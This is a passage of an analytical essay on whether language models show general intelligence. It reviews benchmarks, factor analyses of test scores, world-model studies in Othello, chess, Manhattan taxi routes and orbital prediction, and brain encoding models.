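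Practical reasoning is further behind. Astra's score at operating a computer might count as "competent practical reasoning", but its much lower score at automating long workflows hardly does. Chen and colleagues can reply that many people are brilliant at one thing and mediocre at another. Whether a mixed profile like this amounts to general intelligence depends on how much weight office work gets compared with mathematics, and the three tiers include no such weighting.

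### Lookup tables and known mechanisms

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, objected to the comment's rule that machines should be judged the way people judge each other. He describes the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. All the available facts should count, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but if she learned that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, she would need to look harder, and doing so wouldn't show a bias against apples. By the same reasoning, good answers from an unaided human are better evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a machine that engineers built to produce them.

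Maudlin also brought up a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. Their machine looks up the conversation so far and types the next line from the list. It would do as well in a Turing test as the programmers, but Block thought it was clear that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

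The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Messages in Jones and Bergen's experiment could have up to 300 characters. English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^300, or 10^90, plausible messages of that length. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so the table would need ten billion entries per atom just to cover the judge's opening message. Llama 3.1 405B stores 405 billion weights, which is fewer than 10^13 bits at the usual precision, so it has to compute most of its replies rather than look them up.

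Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant because the example is about what intelligence is, and he seems right. If the table would have no intelligence, then intelligence can't consist in good behaviour. Anyone who defines general intelligence purely by results, as Legg and Hutter do, has to accept that the table would have some. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

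When behaviour is treated only as evidence of intelligence, the size argument matters because it rules out a complete lookup table as a serious explanation for anything a real model does. A mixture of partial memorisation and shallow rules takes up far less space, so it remains a serious rival explanation. Testers can rule it out only with problems the rules wouldn't fit.

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the comment's argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in connecting inputs, other mental states and outputs. But a functionalist needn't accept the argument, because the role includes what happens between input and output, and almost nothing happens there in Block's machine.

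In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He says that nobody can fully explain how the human mind produces behaviour, so there is no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But token prediction, a known mechanism, is enough to explain what language models do, so in his view only behaviour that token prediction can't explain would be evidence of general intelligence.

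There are two problems with this. First, token prediction describes what the training rewards, not what the network learned to do in order to predict well. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, for instance, had learned a general algorithm for its sums. Second, Vannacci's standard would eventually count against people. If neuroscientists ever explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, that explanation would also provide a sufficient mechanism, yet hardly anyone would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

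### Benchmarks, transfer and reliability

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the comment mistakes benchmark scores for intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. It is designed to isolate one skill from its real-world setting, and companies with money at stake can train on its questions or close imitations. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence that transfers to new situations, and that recent claims of AGI succeed only by quietly dropping that requirement.

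Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that success on tests doesn't entail general intelligence, but Chen and colleagues only said that such evidence accumulates. To make this an objection, one has to show that the scores predict very little about performance elsewhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer some evidence of that. In medical studies by Gu and colleagues, models stayed accurate when key inputs were removed, but small changes to the test conditions made them unstable. A model that can answer without the relevant information is probably using some regularity in the questions, and its score will predict little about how it would do with patients.

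Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The 2023 analyses describe models several generations old, and Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast. Productivity also depends on what firms buy and how quickly they reorganise, so it can lag for years after a technology works.

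Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with pictures they had never seen. They rightly say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning outside the trained task. But it does show that new pictures of the same kind are evidently too easy a test of transfer. A fair test needs a new kind of problem, so Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to their argument.

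Commenters at Daily Nous pointed out that although people do invent things, a philosophy professor can usually tell you in which areas her answers are likely to be unreliable. The comment's reply about false memories doesn't address this. One commenter's claim that these areas are completely unpredictable with a language model is surely too strong, but the kind of error matters as well as the number. A colleague who is wrong 5% of the time and knows when to check is more useful than one who is wrong equally often at random.

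### Rating news outlets

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main evidence for a hidden difference between people and models is a study that Quattrociocchi co-authored, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six language models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and had them rate each site as reliable or unreliable. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by fixed criteria such as accuracy and transparency.

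The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this error most often with sites on the political right. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so the models may have rated legitimate conservative outlets as less reliable because they share vocabulary with unreliable ones.

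In another test, the models received only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, dropped from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's dropped only from 0.79 to 0.77. Both models could therefore produce most of their ratings without reading the site.

According to Loru and colleagues, the models may rely on associations between words instead of judging by standards. They coined the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. People and models also prioritized different criteria when they followed the same procedure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people often withheld a firm verdict when the evidence was mixed, while the models answered confidently.

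An earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), by many of the same researchers, covered three models and 2,302 sites. Most of its numbers were nearly the same as those in the later version, but it interpreted them more favorably. It concluded that the models relied on an "implicit understanding of reliability", possibly shaped by their training data. The later version added the comparison with human participants, but the earlier one already included the scores for web addresses alone.

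Neither reading is easy to rule out. A media expert could also rate a famous newspaper from its address because she remembers its reputation, and that wouldn't mean she lacks judgement. The models do seem to have relied on memory when the prompt asked them to assess a page, which is a real failure to follow instructions. But the evidence about their reasoning consists largely of keywords they produced to justify their ratings. Those keywords are also behaviour, which by the critics' own standard can't show the process behind it. The human comparison is better evidence, but it covers small or older models, so it applies less to the systems of late 2026.

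### Whether the scores reflect one ability

Chen and colleagues use success in mathematics, language and science together as evidence for a single conclusion. Their argument is more convincing if the scores have something in common. Psychologists face the same issue when they test people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

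Factor analysis is a way of describing such a pattern with fewer numbers. In the simplest version, each score has one shared part and one part of its own:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here x is the score on test i, in standard deviations from the average. The general factor, g, takes one value for each person or model. The loading, λ, measures how strongly the test depends on g, and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If the e terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for, which is 81% and 64% for these two tests. Across a set of human tests, the share usually averages 40 to 50%.

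Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in language models' test scores. They began with 3,862 entries from a public database, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics. All correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and a mathematics test had the highest loading, at 0.96. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor (a correlation of 0.54), with most of the gain below about ten billion weights.

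The researchers had planned to test a structure with four separate abilities under the general one, but it gave impossible results, including negative variances. They arrived at the final structure after seeing the data. They acknowledge that their tests were narrower than a test battery for humans, with nothing on spatial ability, which probably inflated the general factor.

Even the title of Ilić and Gignac's paper leaves open whether the factor is intelligence or achievement. Intelligence tests are supposed to contain new problems, but a model trained on a lot of text may score well because of learned expertise. If so, bigger models trained on more text would be better at everything. Ilić and Gignac cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who proposed, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy!, that experts write a new set of IQ tests for computers. In the harder version, the computer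 could use only the programs it already had. Factor analysis can't replace such a test, because intelligence and achievement could produce the same correlations.

Later studies have found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. It treats the result partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Its wider set of results includes a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning that was not among those five benchmarks. An older study of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model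 evaluations* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.56. The size of the factor depends a lot on which tests and models are included.

A large general factor is also to be expected because samples of language models mix small and large, old and new, and performance on almost everything improves with size and better training. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen for a similar reason, since both increase with age. The statistician and psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability if each test draws on an overlapping selection of many small independent abilities. A positive manifold is therefore compatible with a single underlying ability but is weak evidence for one. It also does not show that the models perform well, and those in Ilić and Gignac's sample averaged 18% on school mathematics problems.

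### Agreement between different methods

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that correlations between tests can't establish it unless the tests use different methods. Suppose someone measures shyness and anxiety, each by questionnaire and by observers' ratings. The two measures of shyness should agree closely despite the different methods, and more closely than the two questionnaires agree with each other. If the questionnaires correlate most, their scores may reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

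The correlations that Ilić and Gignac published fail a rough version of this check. They classified both HellaSwag and GSM8K as reasoning tests. HellaSwag has a model choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, while GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems with open answers. The two correlate at 0.58. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they classified as a reading test, but in which the model also chooses how to complete a short text. The two tests that share a format are therefore much more closely related than the two that supposedly share an ability. HellaSwag may belong under reading, in which case the classification was wrong. Either way, the label "reasoning" on a benchmark is not good evidence that it measures reasoning.

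The Turing test is a different method from benchmarks, and its results conflict with theirs. Without a persona, GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, which would fail a test of mathematics or law. If both methods measured general intelligence, they should at least rank these two systems the same way. The disagreement suggests that human judges and benchmarks measure different traits, so positive results from each don't converge on one thing the way Perrin's estimates did.

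### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think general intelligence may not be a single thing that different lines of evidence could converge on. Like Legg and Hutter, they define it by the achievement of goals in a wide range of environments, but they see no principled way to weight those goals and environments to produce a single score. They call an intelligence familiar if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses resembles the human one, and strange if it doesn't. They think AI will probably be strange, with superhuman results on some tasks and mistakes that few people would make on others.

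The large general factor is compatible with uneven performance across tasks, because factor analysis compares models with one another and not with people. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on law and 10, 20 and 30 on counting objects, the two tests correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation in their scores. Yet all three models are much better at law than at counting, which would be bizarre in a person.

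Chilson and Schwitzgebel use their view against sceptics who focus on silly errors. Researchers can make an image classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle by altering the picture too slightly for a human to notice. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody infers from this that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also use their view against enthusiasts. If a high IQ score predicts a person's other abilities, it does so because of correlations found in people, and these may not hold for machines. They conclude that a single failure or success shows very little about a system's overall ability. This seems a little too generous about failures, since a lasting inability to count would rule out many tasks.

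This is also the most serious problem for the comment by Chen and colleagues. They propose judging machines by the evidence that suffices for people. But a few good results suffice for a person only because everyone knows roughly what else someone with those results can do. If models have a different mix of abilities, the same results support a narrower conclusion, and testers have to check abilities they could safely assume in a human.

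If a system did better than people at every kind of task, it would come out ahead under any weighting, so not all comparisons with people are arbitrary. But when the system is better at some tasks and people are better at others, the result can depend on the weights. Suppose a system scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in office work, and a person scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, both average 67.5. Anyone who gives mathematics slightly more weight will put the system ahead, and anyone who favours office work will put the person ahead, even if they agree about all four scores.

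## Internal models of the world

A tester who can't check every ability separately could still expect good results on untested tasks if the system had an internal model of the world. Suppose a network has learned from millions of taxi routes through a city. If it has only learned which turns tend to follow which, it will manage ordinary trips but fail when a street is closed. If something in it works like a street map, it can find a way round, even if no taxi in the training data ever went that way. Johnson mentions the "stochastic parrot" objection, which holds that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Finding a world model in a network would count against this objection, at least for the environment that the model covers.

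Researchers who report world models have had at least three standards in mind:

- Readable information: someone can work out the state of the environment from the network's internal activity with a simple probe.
- Used information: changing that activity changes the network's output in the way a different state of the environment would require.
- A coherent model: the network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same situation, tells different situations apart, and can apply what it has learned to new tasks.

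The probe should be simple because a list of chess moves already contains enough information for anyone who knows the rules to work out the position on the board. A complex probe could work it out itself, and the result is only interesting if the probe finds the position already worked out inside the model.

The Nature comment by Chen and colleagues uses a fourth standard. According to a passage that Ali Hasan quoted at Daily Nous, having a world model takes "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed", which means answering counterfactual questions. Anyone can apply this standard by checking a system's answers, without examining its internals. Hasan objected that it conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following a rulebook. His objection is about understanding, so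 it has little force against a claim about competence. A bigger problem is that the standard doesn't specify how many counterfactual questions a system must get right. Almost any language model can answer that a glass would break if it fell on a stone floor, because people have written about broken glasses. If the standard requires correct and consistent answers under any change in circumstances, it comes close to requiring a coherent model, and it is much less clear whether language models meet it.

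### Reading and editing an Othello board

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the contents of many squares, and a single move can change several of them.

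In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It was not told that there was a board, that discs had colours or that C4 was next to B4. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

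Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the state of the board. They recorded its internal activity after each move and trained probes to use that activity to classify every square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, misclassified as few as 1.7%. A nonlinear probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried it on an untrained network, where its error rate stayed at about 26%. The information about the board was therefore mostly the result of training.

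That only shows that the board was readable. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues picked one square in a position and adjusted the internal activity until the probe reported a different disc there. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer because those layers partly restored the original board. The list of moves given to the network stayed the same. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The result on the impossible boards is the most impressive, since no memorised game could have supplied the right moves.

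In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for the same black disc changes with every move. With those labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Editing also became simpler, because adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity could change a disc's owner or remove the disc. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

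Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal model of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the network's predictions correctly, so the network seems to have both a world model and shortcuts.

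In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Using a method that needs no labelled examples, they matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

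### Chess and hidden variables

Random Othello games make unusually good training data because they cover the possible positions evenly. Human players leave most positions unexplored, and the Othello techniques worked poorly on a network trained on about 110,000 human games. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed chess as a harder test in which the exact state is known. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there had been too few human Othello games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time.

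The larger of Karvonen's two networks made legal chess moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a random sample had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's internal representation of the board to delete a piece it was about to move. When its moves were checked against a board without that piece, 92% were legal with the edit. Only 40.5% were legal without it, mostly because the network still tried to move the missing piece. The edits were less precise than in Othello and blurred the represented positions of some other pieces.

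The network had also learned to represent the players' skill, which the board does not show. Probes could tell strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, although probes of an untrained network already reached 69.3%. Karvonen computed a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, pushing the activity in that direction raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Without this change, the network was probably imitating weak players because the random moves resembled theirs. If so, a model that imitates people can perform below its ability when its context suggests an unskilled author, and a test score alone would not reveal that.

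### Places, dates and directions in language models

Othello and chess have exact rules and few squares. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar representations in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-2 models tens of thousands of headlines and names of places, historical figures and artworks, recorded the internal activity at the end of each one, and fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from that activity. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the true values (an R² of 0.91) for places around the world, 84% for the death years of historical figures and 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

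A probe could predict places' coordinates accurately even if the model contained no map. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where each country is from its own training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error would be 0.5 by chance, and it rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but not in the right spot. The researchers took this as only weak evidence that the model itself contains the geometry.

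Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons (individual numbers inside a layer) that varied with place or date. Fixing one such neuron at different values changed the decade that a smaller Llama-2 model gave for famous songs, films and books, so the model uses some of the information. But knowing where cities are is different from predicting what happens in them, and they say that such representations are not a dynamic causal world model. Their findings also clearly illustrate the common-cause problem.

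Later work has done more to expand the range of information that can be read from models than to meet the stricter standards. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly. If the model represented space as a set of directions, adding its direction for "above" to its direction for "left" should give its direction for "above and to the left". In the full activity, such sums were off by an average of 67 degrees. When the researchers reduced the activity to a few main dimensions, the average error fell to 6 degrees. This geometry is therefore a small part of the model's activity, though they also report evidence from edits that the model uses it. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language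 Model Embeddings* (2026) recovered times and places from embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models output to represent a text. This method doesn't require access to a model's inner layers, but for the same reason it can't show that a model uses the information to produce its answers.

The language models in these editing experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. These studies show that training on text can produce internal states that track the world, but they are much weaker evidence about how far such states guide a system like Astra.

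### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual tests are too easy. They imagined a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. Predicting legal moves is better evidence in Othello, where an untrained network's predictions were usually illegal, but even there legal moves don't reveal everything about the state of the board.

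The alternative tests rest on a theorem from the theory of formal languages. Two sequences of steps that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, while two that lead to different states differ in at least one continuation, which may be many steps long. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two measures. Compression measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether it finds the right differences between the continuations when the sequences lead to different states.

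Their main example was Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of a network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones that still left the destination reachable.

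| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with noise | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

(The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect.) The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that nearly every trip with a detour failed. The training routes in the first row averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only roughly a third of trips would include one. The network lacked a usable map, even though it usually found the true shortest route when there were no detours and a probe could read its location from its internal activity.

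The random-walk network is harder to judge. It coped with detours at 10% of turns, and 74% of its routes were valid even when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random. It was also nearly perfect at telling apart routes to different places, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. When the researchers drew a map from its routes, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the result looked much more like Manhattan. Still, a driver who could recover from detours as well as this network would seem to know the city fairly well. Coherence is a matter of degree, and a system can be useful even if its map is inaccurate.

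The same measures largely support the original Othello result. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and it played nearly perfect games after forced detours. The network trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as it was forced into a detour. In both Othello and Manhattan, varied and even aimless training data produced a better world model than expert behaviour did. Experts rarely get into bad positions, so their games contain little information about how to recover from them.

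Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the seating completely, but it did poorly when they left several arrangements open. Its compression score was only 0.21, which means that when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often disagreed with itself about which further statements were possible. This bears directly on the Nature comment, because asking whether a further statement is possible is close to asking a counterfactual question. GPT-4 could answer such questions one at a time, but its answers were inconsistent with each other. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and a newer model that wrote out all six possible seatings before answering would probably do much better, so the result shouldn't count for much against the systems of late 2026.

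The networks' design may also explain some of the failures. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers to transformers trained on the Manhattan task improved performance substantially, while widening each layer hardly helped. The paper also changed the test routes so that a failure to plan far ahead would not look like an error in the model's map. But Vafa and colleagues' two larger networks already had 48 layers, as many as those in the later paper, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

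### From orbits to gravity

A world model should also be useful for tasks that it wasn't made for. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets with geometrical rules that predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity explained those rules and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

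Researchers simulated planets orbiting suns in many solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. It became accurate even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the right output was the force on the planet. If the transformer had already organised its predictions around Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the other forces right, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, and it produced a nonsensical one that looked nothing like Newton's law. They also got different formulas from different subsets of the data.

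Their general method, the inductive bias probe, tests what a network assumes when it has very little data. For Othello, it works like this. Researchers give each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that the label depends only on the position. They train the network on a few games with these labels, have it label some other games, and repeat the process with new random labels. Let φ(x) be the position that a sequence of moves x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the label the network gives x after training on a small dataset D. Two quantities summarise the results:

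$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if games that end in the same position get the same label. D-IB is high if games that end in different positions often get different labels. Both measures are necessary, because a network that labels everything 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. For orbits, where states and outputs are continuous, the researchers used a more general version that compares the network with an ideal learner given the true state.

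In Othello, networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next rather than by the position itself. This is compatible with the editing experiments, which showed that the network uses the board to choose moves, the task it had learned. The inductive bias probe tested how the network learns something new about boards, and there it relied more on the set of legal moves, even though it had information about the position. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that did better on the probe did better on new tasks that depended on the true state, so the measure has some practical value.

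The transformer's failure to find Newton's laws doesn't by itself count against general intelligence, since Kepler didn't find them either and he was certainly intelligent. But Kepler applied the same rules to every planet, while the transformer's implied law of gravity varied with the data. A small network trained only on coordinates also has none of the physics that a large language model can learn from textbooks, so the result is stronger evidence about what prediction alone teaches than about what Astra can do. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and that the reason remained unclear.

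### Competence that guarantees a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one broad class of agents must have a world model. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model. The agents' environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. An agent can see the current state completely and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

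An agent here is any fixed rule that takes a history and a goal and yields an action. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between such chains. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem requires that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. It then says that anyone who knows which actions the agent would choose for which goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

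$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action leads to a certain state half the time, so P is 0.5, and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.1. If it can handle goals with 10 steps, the error in its estimate of P is at most 0.25. The limit falls to 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000. Longer goals require a better model because small errors about each step add up. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit for 100 steps is about 0.015, so the agent could be wrong by more than the probability itself and still meet the 90% requirement.

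The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. Similarly, a gambler might be asked to bet either that a bent coin will land heads at least k times in 100 tosses or that it won't. If she bets well for every k, the value of k at which she changes sides shows roughly how often she expects heads. An agent that reliably picks the more achievable of two goals likewise reveals the probabilities that its choice depends on. Richens and colleagues also proved that this fails for agents that are only good at goals they can reach with their next action, because even perfect choices between such goals put no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

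The taxi networks are not a counterexample to the theorem, because each trip had a single destination and the theorem is about agents that succeed at a wide range of goals with several steps. The theorem also does not strictly apply to language models working in the real world, which they see only in part and which keeps changing. But Richens and colleagues report that their method recovered accurate world models even from agents that fell far short of the required competence, so the connection may hold beyond the cases the proof covers.

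The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. It would apply even to a look-up table like the one Block imagined, if the table listed a good action for every history and goal. A world model in this sense is information contained in the agent's pattern of choices. It needn't be a separate component that a probe could find, and having such a model doesn't settle whether the system thinks.

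Where the theorem applies, world models and general competence are not independent evidence. An agent that can reach the full range of goals must have a world model, so finding one in an agent already known to have that competence adds no further evidence (the likelihood ratio is 1). Although the absence of a world model would rule out that range of competence, its presence proves little by itself. The Othello network has an excellent model of its board but can only list moves.

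In practice, though, nobody has tested a system on the full range of goals. A world model that researchers find by probing and editing can therefore give them a reason, beyond the test results, to expect success on untested goals, especially if the model is coherent. This applies only to the environment the model covers, and so far researchers have shown coherent models far more convincingly in board games than in anything like ordinary life.

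## Similarity to the human brain

The argument from similarity to the brain is less direct than the argument from world models, since a world model would help any system. Human brains produce general intelligence, so a network whose internal activity resembles theirs may share some of what makes people intelligent. The strength of this argument depends on how researchers measure the resemblance and which part of the brain the network resembles.

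### Encoding models and noise ceilings

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the internal activity of a network. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built such models with a set of brain scans that several earlier studies had used. The procedure has four steps:

1. Nine people read 96 short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. After each sentence, functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue (voxels). The experimenters repeat everything three times and average the results to reduce noise.
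2. GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion weights, receives the same sentences, each with the earlier sentences of its passage as context. Researchers take its activity at one layer and add up the numbers for all the tokens in a sentence, which leaves a list of 1,600 numbers per sentence.
3. For each voxel, a regression finds the weighted sum of those 1,600 numbers that best predicts the voxel's activity. There are only 384 sentences, so an unrestricted regression could fit them perfectly without having found any real pattern. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights.
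4. The researchers test the regression on sentences that they kept out of the fitting.

The score compares the regression's errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{average}}}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the network's activity was no help.

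Actual scores are small. GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variation in these voxels when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. But even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because much of any scan is noise. Researchers therefore estimate the highest score that any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's score by it. One way is to record the same person's response to the same sentences twice. If the two recordings of a voxel correlate at 0.25 and their noise is unrelated, the sentences account for 25% of the variation in a single recording, so a regression that explains 10% has explained 40% of what it could. Averaging three recordings would raise the ceiling to 50%. Another way is to predict one person's responses from other people's, which misses any response that is consistent but unique to that person. Either way, an error in the estimated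 ceiling distorts the final score. If the true ceiling is 25% and the estimate is 12.5%, the final score is twice what it should be.

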